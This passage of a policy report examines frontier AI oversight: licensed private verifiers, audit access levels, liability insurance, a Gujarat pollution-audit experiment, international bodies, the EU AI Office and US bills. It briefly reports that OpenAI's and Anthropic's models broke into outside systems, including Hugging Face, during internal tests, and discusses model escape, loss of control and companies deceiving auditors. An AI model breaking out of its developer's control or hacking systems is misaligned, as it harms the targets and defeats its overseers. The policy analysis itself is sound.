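|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | The government | The government | The developer, which must buy the service | It meets a legal duty | Its methods do not achieve the outcomes |
| Ball | The private body writes the standards; legislators could add targets later | A government commission | Left open | A shield from tort suits over misuse by others | Negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations |
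| Fathom | The government, after public feedback | A state or the federal government | Left open | A seal of approval, plus legal protection if the state adds it | It does not stay independent of industry |
| Connecticut's pilot | Each applicant proposes them and the state approves | The Department of Consumer Protection | Left open | Evidence for some private lawsuits | Ineffective checks, lack of independence, harm that exposes a flaw in its methods, or the public interest |

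Only Hadfield and Clark's design and Fathom's have the government choose the outcomes from the start. Ball's and Connecticut's designs leave much of that choice to the verifier, which brings back the problem of private bodies making political decisions.

California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, has changed substantially. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by certified models. Within weeks, the bill offered only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut, according to an analysis for the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025). By January 2026, lawmakers had rebuilt the bill around a new state commission, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026)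 shows.

California's legislature passed SB 813 on August 30, 2026, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Accounts from that summer that call the bill a failure are therefore out of date. The bill directs the state to set up a framework for designating IVOs. It passed 53 to 4 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, Sen. McNerney's office reported, and then went to Governor Gavin Newsom. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) notes that Virginia has been more cautious and told a state commission to study the model.

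In Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's scheme because it would make verification compulsory. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill has been pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July. The largest frontier developers, measured by revenue and development spending, would have to undergo continuing assessments by licensed IVOs, according to BillTrack50. The IVOs would check whether each developer's safety framework did enough to reduce catastrophic risk. An under secretary would license and oversee the IVOs, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

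Besides relying on IVOs, the bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws that put new duties on developers in areas such as auditing. It might not override Connecticut's pilot, since no developer has to join it.

### What a verifier would need to see

A license does not help a verifier much if the developer decides what the verifier may look at. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes four levels of audit and the access each requires. Its nearly fifty authors include Ball, Weil and Fathom's Bri Treece, though not all of them endorse every claim.

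In a first-level audit, the auditor spends a few weeks testing several versions of a model, some with safeguards switched off. The auditor receives limited internal information about the model and takes the company's word for most other things. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at this level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor sees more of how the model arrives at its outputs, reads records of past decisions, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests. This could reveal that the company had published only its most favorable results, but it would not uncover a hidden training run.

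The third level would probably uncover one, because auditors have full access to every model, monitor the company continuously over several years and have the authority to examine anything that concerns them. The fourth level is designed for a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors, and adds tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. They recommended the first level for all frontier AI and, in the near term, the second for the most advanced developers.

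Access to information is a bigger obstacle than cost, which is minor for companies of this size. Connecticut's act, for example, gives IVOs no right to see anything. If a developer refuses to share its internal records, an IVO can only withhold its verification.

Verifiers would also find it difficult to stay independent in such a small industry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on any single client. Rules in other fields often become strict when one client supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. A verifier with equally valuable clients would need at least ten of them to keep each at or below 10 percent. That is most of the frontier industry, so few clients would remain for its competitors. A verifier could take on work outside frontier AI, or the government could set a higher limit. But Hadfield and Clark themselves say competition may fail where only two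 or three companies develop a type of AI.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that competition would make verifiers lenient, because they want repeat business and developers can choose whichever verifier grades most gently. Like the Council on Foreign Relations, Weil compares verifiers to credit-rating agencies. Weil says a liability shield would make matters worse, because developers would do what earned the shield rather than whatever reduced risk most cheaply.

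Proponents answer that the government can revoke a lax verifier's license. Weil replies that revoking licenses requires a public body with enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had such a body, it would have much less need for private verifiers.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger, noting that nobody formally oversaw the rating agencies, which were also protected from liability for their errors, and that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes. They still think that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand companies, and that competing regulators would expose each other's cheating. The first argument is weak for frontier AI, since there might be almost as many verifiers as developers.

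But Weil's argument also goes too far. Checking a sample of someone else's work takes fewer people than doing all the work, so a government that can't test every frontier model could still be able to catch a dishonest verifier.

Brundage and colleagues share Weil's worry about payment. They say letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they wanted progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. But the White House accord's signatories are due to hire their own auditors by December 31.

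### Mandatory insurance

Weil would replace the verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would assess each developer's risk. Insurers would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose clients if they charged too much. They could hire the same specialists as an IVO and refuse to continue coverage until the developer fixed a problem. The government would set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay claims, neither of which requires expertise in AI.

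Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks UL's history supports insurance instead. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when electrical faults burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for the testing, but it still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they care about the mark. But the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack might not be the developer's customers.

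Critics say that insurers have no record of losses to use in pricing coverage for frontier AI. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had such records. Insurers could charge more when a model was hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for being open. Some also doubt that an insurance policy could keep up with the technology. Weil proposes one-year policies that cover the whole company, with a new assessment if the developer takes a step such as starting a new frontier training run or releasing a model's weights.

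Catastrophes are a much harder problem. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and no insurer could pay for anything on that scale. An insurer can lose no more than its assets, so it has little reason to charge for the most extreme risks. Weil concedes that for those risks it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He suggests that all frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe caused by one of them, or the government could cover part of it. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

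Weil also argues that many precautions, such as better security against model theft, reduce both small and large losses. This argument is convincing for cyberattacks, which happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, but less so for biological weapons, where the first large claim could come from the catastrophe itself. Weil would keep some public oversight for extreme risks, but that oversight would need the expertise he doubts governments have.

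Insurance also depends on the liability that Ball wants to remove. If developers owed nothing when someone misused a model, their insurers would have no reason to check whether the model was easy to misuse. A legislature could not adopt both proposals in full, but it could shield developers from liability for small harms and require insurance for larger ones.

### The Gujarat experiment

There is good experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the verifier, though it comes from factory pollution audits rather than AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential had to commission a yearly emissions audit under a system a court ordered in 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor,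 who sent the report to the regulator.

The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a treatment group, while the others continued to hire auditors as before. They assigned each factory in the treatment group an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then back-checked the auditors' measurements by repeating them at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy in these back-checks.

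Under the old system, auditors hired by the factories reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors in the treatment group were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more honestly under the new rules, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' character.

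Emissions from the treatment factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the treatment factories got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together.

Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy for AI. A government could charge developers a fee and draw a verifier's name from a list without knowing much about AI. But it would need enough qualified verifiers to make a draw worthwhile, and developers would probably object to showing their secrets to a company they had not chosen. The proposals by Hadfield and Clark and by Ball, like the Connecticut act, let developers choose their own verifier.

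Back-checks would be harder for AI than for chimney smoke, which a technician can measure again and compare with a legal limit. Most of the world's rules on AI evaluation do not define what counts as failing. But a government institute with access to the same version of a model could repeat a sample of a verifier's tests. That would show whether the verifier had reported its results honestly, though not whether it had chosen the right tests.

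Gujarat also had a working regulator. It required the audits, allowed the researchers to change the rules and received the reports. It could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off. It tended to save these penalties for extreme violations, which probably explains why the worst polluters improved most. In a country without such a regulator, better rules for auditors might still produce honest reports, but an AI developer could ignore the findings.

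## An international body for states without a regulator

Most governments have no equivalent of Gujarat's regulator to oversee frontier AI and will probably never be able to test the models alone, so some want to share the testing.

A frontier model is much the same software everywhere. If it can help an amateur make a toxin in Norway, it can do so in Indonesia, so Indonesia's government would learn little by repeating Norway's test. Some results vary by country, since a safeguard that holds in English may fail in Swahili, but adding a language to a shared test takes far less work than building a new test. There are also few companies to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks international rules could focus on five to ten.

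Staffing a testing institute in every country would be harder than funding one. According to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), the government institutes that test frontier models have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff each. If all 193 UN members founded one with that budget, the total would be just under $2 billion, which is affordable. But the institutes would need several thousand specialists of a kind that even rich governments struggle to hire. Developers would also be reluctant to show unreleased models to so many governments, since each would be another target for thieves.

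Britain and the United States have already tried sharing the work. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, their two institutes jointly assessed its hacking ability and published the results a week later. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. A ministry in any country could use that finding without employing its own testers. It would also inherit any mistake in the finding, and if every country relied on the same tester, the mistake might go unnoticed.

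### Advising, measuring, setting standards and binding

An international body can advise governments by collecting evidence and explaining it. It can test models itself or organize others to do so. It can set standards, such as the test score at which a model counts as dangerous. It can also order a company or a state to act and punish a refusal. Governments have often given international bodies the power to advise, but very rarely the power to give binding orders.

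| Body | Who belongs to it | Advises | Measures | Sets standards | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Individual experts | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN global dialogue | All UN members | Yes, through discussion | No | No | No |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Eleven members, mostly rich | Yes | Yes, through its members | Shared methods at most | No |
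| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Probably | Nothing announced | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |
| EU AI Office | Acts for 27 states | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the rest of the Commission | Yes |

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence, and governments meet regularly in the dialogue to discuss it. On September 21, 2026, the panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres then encouraged frontier labs and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel depends on their cooperation because it cannot require a company to show it an unreleased model.

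The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, connects the government bodies that test frontier AI. It is the closest thing to a shared testing laboratory, but its members still own the laboratories. A country without an institute can read what the members publish but has no right to order a test.

Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, a year after China proposed the organization. The founders include Russia, Brazil and Cuba as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Gokce (2026) reports in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* that the agreement sets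 up an independent intergovernmental organization to promote cooperation and keep AI safe, fair and beneficial. Nothing announced so far would let a founding member such as Laos have the organization examine an AI model, whether Chinese or not.

### The EU's AI Office

Only the AI Office has all four powers, and it has them because 27 states agreed to let one body supervise general-purpose models for all of them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains how the AI Act divides supervision between the office and national authorities. The office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems, such as recruitment software that a Spanish company builds on another company's model. The Act leaves national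 security to the states.

The states therefore gave up the power to investigate or fine a model developer under the Act, which most of them could not have used. France gave up more, since it has a testing body and its own developer, Mistral AI, which the EU now supervises. The powers the states kept are also more limited for now than they look. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

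The office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office can also interview a company's staff and that Brussels can cut the company off from the European market. The Commission added 38 people to the office for this work.

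The AI Office began with the mildest of these powers, formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says the first were sent on August 24. Mondaq gives the date as August 29. More than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data had to supply them and explain how they complied with copyright rules. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor a model after release.

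Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has described using outside testers as an obligation under the EU AI Act, but the commitment comes from the voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not. So even the EU, the strongest supranational regulator, relies partly on voluntary commitments for independent testing.

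The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including one at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, were a harder case for the office. Both companies told the Commission before the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press and still lacked an overall picture. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report incidents therefore cannot cover those a company has not noticed.

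The office sent both companies specific questions that autumn and received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who said formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, as of December 6, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company over the incidents.

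Any investigation will face a legal difficulty, because the Act exempts research and the models caused their damage during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, since Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of developing their most capable models. But legal experts doubted in October that the Act covers internal research. If they are right, the authority that 27 states have pooled applies to models on the European market but not to some of the danger that arises earlier, in a laboratory in California.

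Four months is too short a time to call the office a failure. It has obtained written answers under threat of a fine for misleading ones, whereas Britain's institute could only have asked for them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

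Pooling has given the public little more access to the regulator. The office's complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and insiders can send anonymous reports, but neither option is open to a Latvian citizen who simply believes that a model is dangerous.

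Other regions would find this hard to copy. The AI Office started with a single market that developers want to sell in, a court whose rulings bind the member states, and a parent institution that has fined foreign companies for decades. The African Union has adopted a continental AI strategy, but its 55 members have not given it comparable powers over companies.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

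Supporters of a worldwide body usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The IAEA is an imperfect model for countries without a regulator, because it leaves the licensing of reactors to national regulators and, when it finds a violation, can only report the state to the UN Security Council.

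Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency keeps this division of labor. Each state would regulate the developers and data centers on its own territory, and the agency would harmonize the national regimes and check that they worked. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. The agency would grow in stages, starting with evaluations of frontier models and a stronger network of national institutes. States would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would monitor compliance and finally test inspections of data centers.

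Belfield describes one way for auditors to find a secret training run without seeing what anyone is computing. The auditors send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not return a solution in time may be running undeclared work.

A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would pressure states to join. A state could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified that state's regulation of frontier AI. A country with no regulator would have to create one or do without the chips. The agency would therefore replace few national regulators, and it might lead some countries to set them up.

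The plan depends on chips remaining scarce and easy to trace. Only one to three companies can do the work at many steps of the chip supply chain, whereas each of the sensitive goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the case would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Unlike uranium, a trained model can also be copied, so an agency that tracked every chip still could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, within two weeks of its release.

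Governments took up the idea in September 2026, when leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) put the number at 21 countries and the EU in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

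The statement asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access, but it does not say who would make the testing mandatory. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution would have the power to set standards and perhaps to measure, but even an urgent meeting of states would not bind anyone.

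Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the statement together. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In a Politico interview relayed by enikos.gr's *AI*, Stubb said he would prefer to put the institution inside the UN but wants to leave that open so that nobody rejects it for that reason alone. In the same interview, Støre said he hopes that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 will take up the work.

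OpenAI has joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog, Gizmodo reports, but it wants the United States to lead in setting global standards. US leadership would bring in the government with the most power over the developers, which Stubb and Støre have not managed to do. It would also mean asking other countries to accept standards from a government that made a developer switch off their access in June without warning, so an allied government might reasonably want a vote before agreeing.

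### Whether the states that host developers would submit

Neither the United States nor China signed the September statement, and both have rejected calls to slow AI development, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were also missing at the launch. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks this will not change. He argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that other countries would do better to regulate how people use the models.

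The nuclear precedent supports Leicht's position more than Støre's. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and does not oblige them to accept the inspections it imposes on other members. An AI agency built the same way could end up inspecting every country except the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers.

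Belfield proposes using access to chips to put pressure on states, but the United States and its allies control most of the supply. Withholding chips would put pressure on Kenya or Kazakhstan, and some on China, but none on the United States, because it would have to do the withholding.

Access to customers is a better answer. The EU did not need the United States to sign anything before sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and both replied because they sell in Europe. Other countries may gain from this without doing anything. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so a developer that adopts them for Europe will probably adopt them everywhere. They also cite the counterargument that a developer can sell the same model worldwide and give its risk assessments only to the Europeans. Both could be true, in which case a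 country such as Brazil would get a safer model but not the documents that show how safe it is.

This leverage requires a large market and a willingness to risk retaliation. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Moldova could hardly risk that alone. The signatories of the September statement could together make a shared test a condition of sale in all their countries, and developers would find it expensive to abandon all those markets. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the statement is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a testing regime.

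Of the tasks an international body could take on, testing models needs the least consent. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 without a treaty with China that covered it, because the model was on the market. They would have needed a developer's help to test an unreleased model or switch off the safeguards on a closed one. The refusal of Washington and Beijing rules out a treaty that binds them, at least for now, but it does not prevent other states from setting up a common laboratory to test released models.

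### Whether poorer countries would have a say

Such a laboratory could still serve its founders better than its other users. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count only two Global South countries among the eleven members of the institutes' network, Kenya and Singapore, and Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, but none was African or from South or Southeast Asia, according to Schwab and colleagues. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee in 2025, after it had finished the text. Even the September statement, which refers to "countries across all regions", had two African signatories at its launch and none from Latin America.

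Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The World AI Cooperation Organization has given poorer countries more seats than the network has. But it has no known power to test anything, and its host is one of the two countries whose developers most need testing. Kazakhstan has joined the organization and also signed the September statement, which seems a sensible hedge.

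The lack of a voice also affects what gets tested. Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the institutes look for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but ignore systems that governments already use on their citizens. They audited one such system in Latin America, which scored 3.9 million children for their risk of abuse or neglect, and found that in practice it mostly detected poverty. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems across the Global South in ten years. The shortage is real, though their organization, the Eticas Foundation, does such audits and would benefit from more demand for them. They argue that development banks and charities should require an independent evaluation of the AI they pay for, which would not need a regulator or a treaty.

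This is a good reason not to spend all the money and attention on a frontier testing body, but a weaker reason to go without one. Under the EU's division of labor, a shared body could examine the models while each country supervised the systems used in its own hospitals and welfare offices, though that again assumes each country has an authority able to do so.

Defenders of an international body can also argue that poorer countries would give up little by joining. At present, developers and the American government decide which models reach Kenya, and Kenya has no vote in those decisions. A minority vote on an international board would be an improvement. This argument works only if the body leaves Kenya free to disagree. After 1999, an international administration governed Kosovo, and the people there could not vote it out. Few governments would accept a similar arrangement for AI.

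How much a vote matters depends on which of the four powers the body has. A country can accept a measurement and still make its own decision, as many do with medicines that the World Health Organization has vetted. Votes matter more for standards, because the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release depends on how much risk people will accept in return for its benefits. A country short of doctors may reasonably set a different threshold than Norway would. Poorer countries therefore have more to gain from votes on thresholds than from places in the laboratory. But to set its own threshold, a government still needs someone on staff who can understand the test results.

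## A public regulator first

Many people think a government needs the power from the start to set standards and stop a dangerous model, not just a few staff who can read test results, and that outside bodies should only assist it. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, gave the reason in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

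On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals made the same case to the Senate in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies also signed. They asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set and enforce binding standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules. They gave the companies some credit for recent voluntary disclosures, but noted that the companies decide how far these go. The letter does not name an agency to set and enforce the standards or explain how it would find staff.

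The 2008 financial crisis is another argument for public control, because private checks failed and governments paid for the rescue. If the public will bear the losses from a catastrophe, it has a good claim to control the risk beforehand.

### Amodei's aviation-style agency

One of the most detailed proposals comes from Amodei, who heads a company it would regulate. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes regulating them roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei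 would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favoritism. Quartz (2026) reports that companies that broke the rules would owe penalties tied to their worldwide revenue.

Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency laws. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, so early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. A statute written in 2026 could have the same problems, although legislators now have actual incidents to study.

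Amodei would accept testing by a public agency or by private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, as in Hadfield and Clark's scheme. This is still a public-regulator proposal because the government decides what happens after a bad result.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, summarizes them in detail. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test models, and evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend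 that period. An agency such as CAISI would also set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block the training or use of a model that lacked those safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also plans to try its own waiting period of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The gap between 14 days and 60 could arise because competition limits how cautious a single company can be, or because companies find it easier to propose limits than to accept them.

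### Who could stop a model

Six weeks before the November essay, Anthropic was asking Congress for much less. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill the company had shared with congressional offices. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each large developer and its models. The developer could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

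The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and the bill would bar every other agency from suspending it. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

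Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court order, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Cimino added that courts already act quickly on urgent workplace and chemical hazards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this defense in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He replies that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should halt a model first and argue later. He also worries that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

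The June directive supports both, since it took effect within hours but no other agency reviewed it. A law could let a regulator suspend a model at once but require a judge to review the order within days.

The thresholds are harder to defend. Mowshowitz points out that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met them. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken them from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. The draft does let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which matters because the summer's break-ins happened during internal tests.

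The SAFE AI Act would give the government a larger role. Jacobs, fellow Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft around the start of December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The draft would also put government evaluators inside the companies and limit the growth of capabilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR bill is stricter and would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

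| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can stop it | Grounds for stopping it | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | An agency or authorized private organizations | The government | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | They stand unless federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold | The bill overrides some of them |
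| Amodei, November | An agency or licensed private organizations, some of them inside the company | A qualified agency | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities above a threshold without the required safeguards | States can go further in most areas |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The government | In an emergency, serious and immediate danger | States can go further |

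The SAFE AI Act's emergency power and Anthropic's October draft may set similar standards for how close a danger must be. They differ more on whose evidence counts and who gives the order. Amodei's November outline is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to Anthropic's draft, because it would let an agency act before a danger is imminent. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants, partly because the company's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legislative language. But Congress negotiates over bill text, so until Anthropic replaces the draft, it is a better guide than the outline to what the company would accept. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER bill.

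Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take this view furthest, proposing a Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Under their bills, companies could not train or modify advanced models until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A slow start would delay the companies' work, which gives them a reason to help the department hire. But a president who opposed AI could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving posts empty.

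### Whether an agency could do the work

An agency with the power to block models also needs to be able to tell which ones to block. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI plan that, like Amodei's, relies on CAISI. The plan lists obligations, such as evaluations for severe risks, without stating what must be in place before anyone can carry them out.

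The staffing gap between developers and regulators is large. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees into alignment, security and monitoring, on top of the dozens already moved, while the European Commission added 38 people to its AI Office to enforce the law against every developer. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Private evaluators could do much of the testing, but the agency would still need staff who could recognize a bad evaluation. The FAA is also only partly reassuring as a model, since Hadfield and Clark cite its underfunded oversight of Boeing as a warning.

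An understaffed agency would also be slow. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), David Sacks predicted a "DMV for AI" in August, referring to the American offices known for their long lines, and said that the FAA and the drug regulator take years to approve products. Amodei wrote in his June essay that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and warned that AI discoveries could overload the system. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended. Congress could let models go on sale automatically after a deadline, but then an agency with too few testers would approve models it had not examined.

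Sacks also expects China to win if American companies have to wait. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies held models back for testing, their Chinese competitors would have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap would probably stay about the same. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, but they weaken the case against a short review before release.

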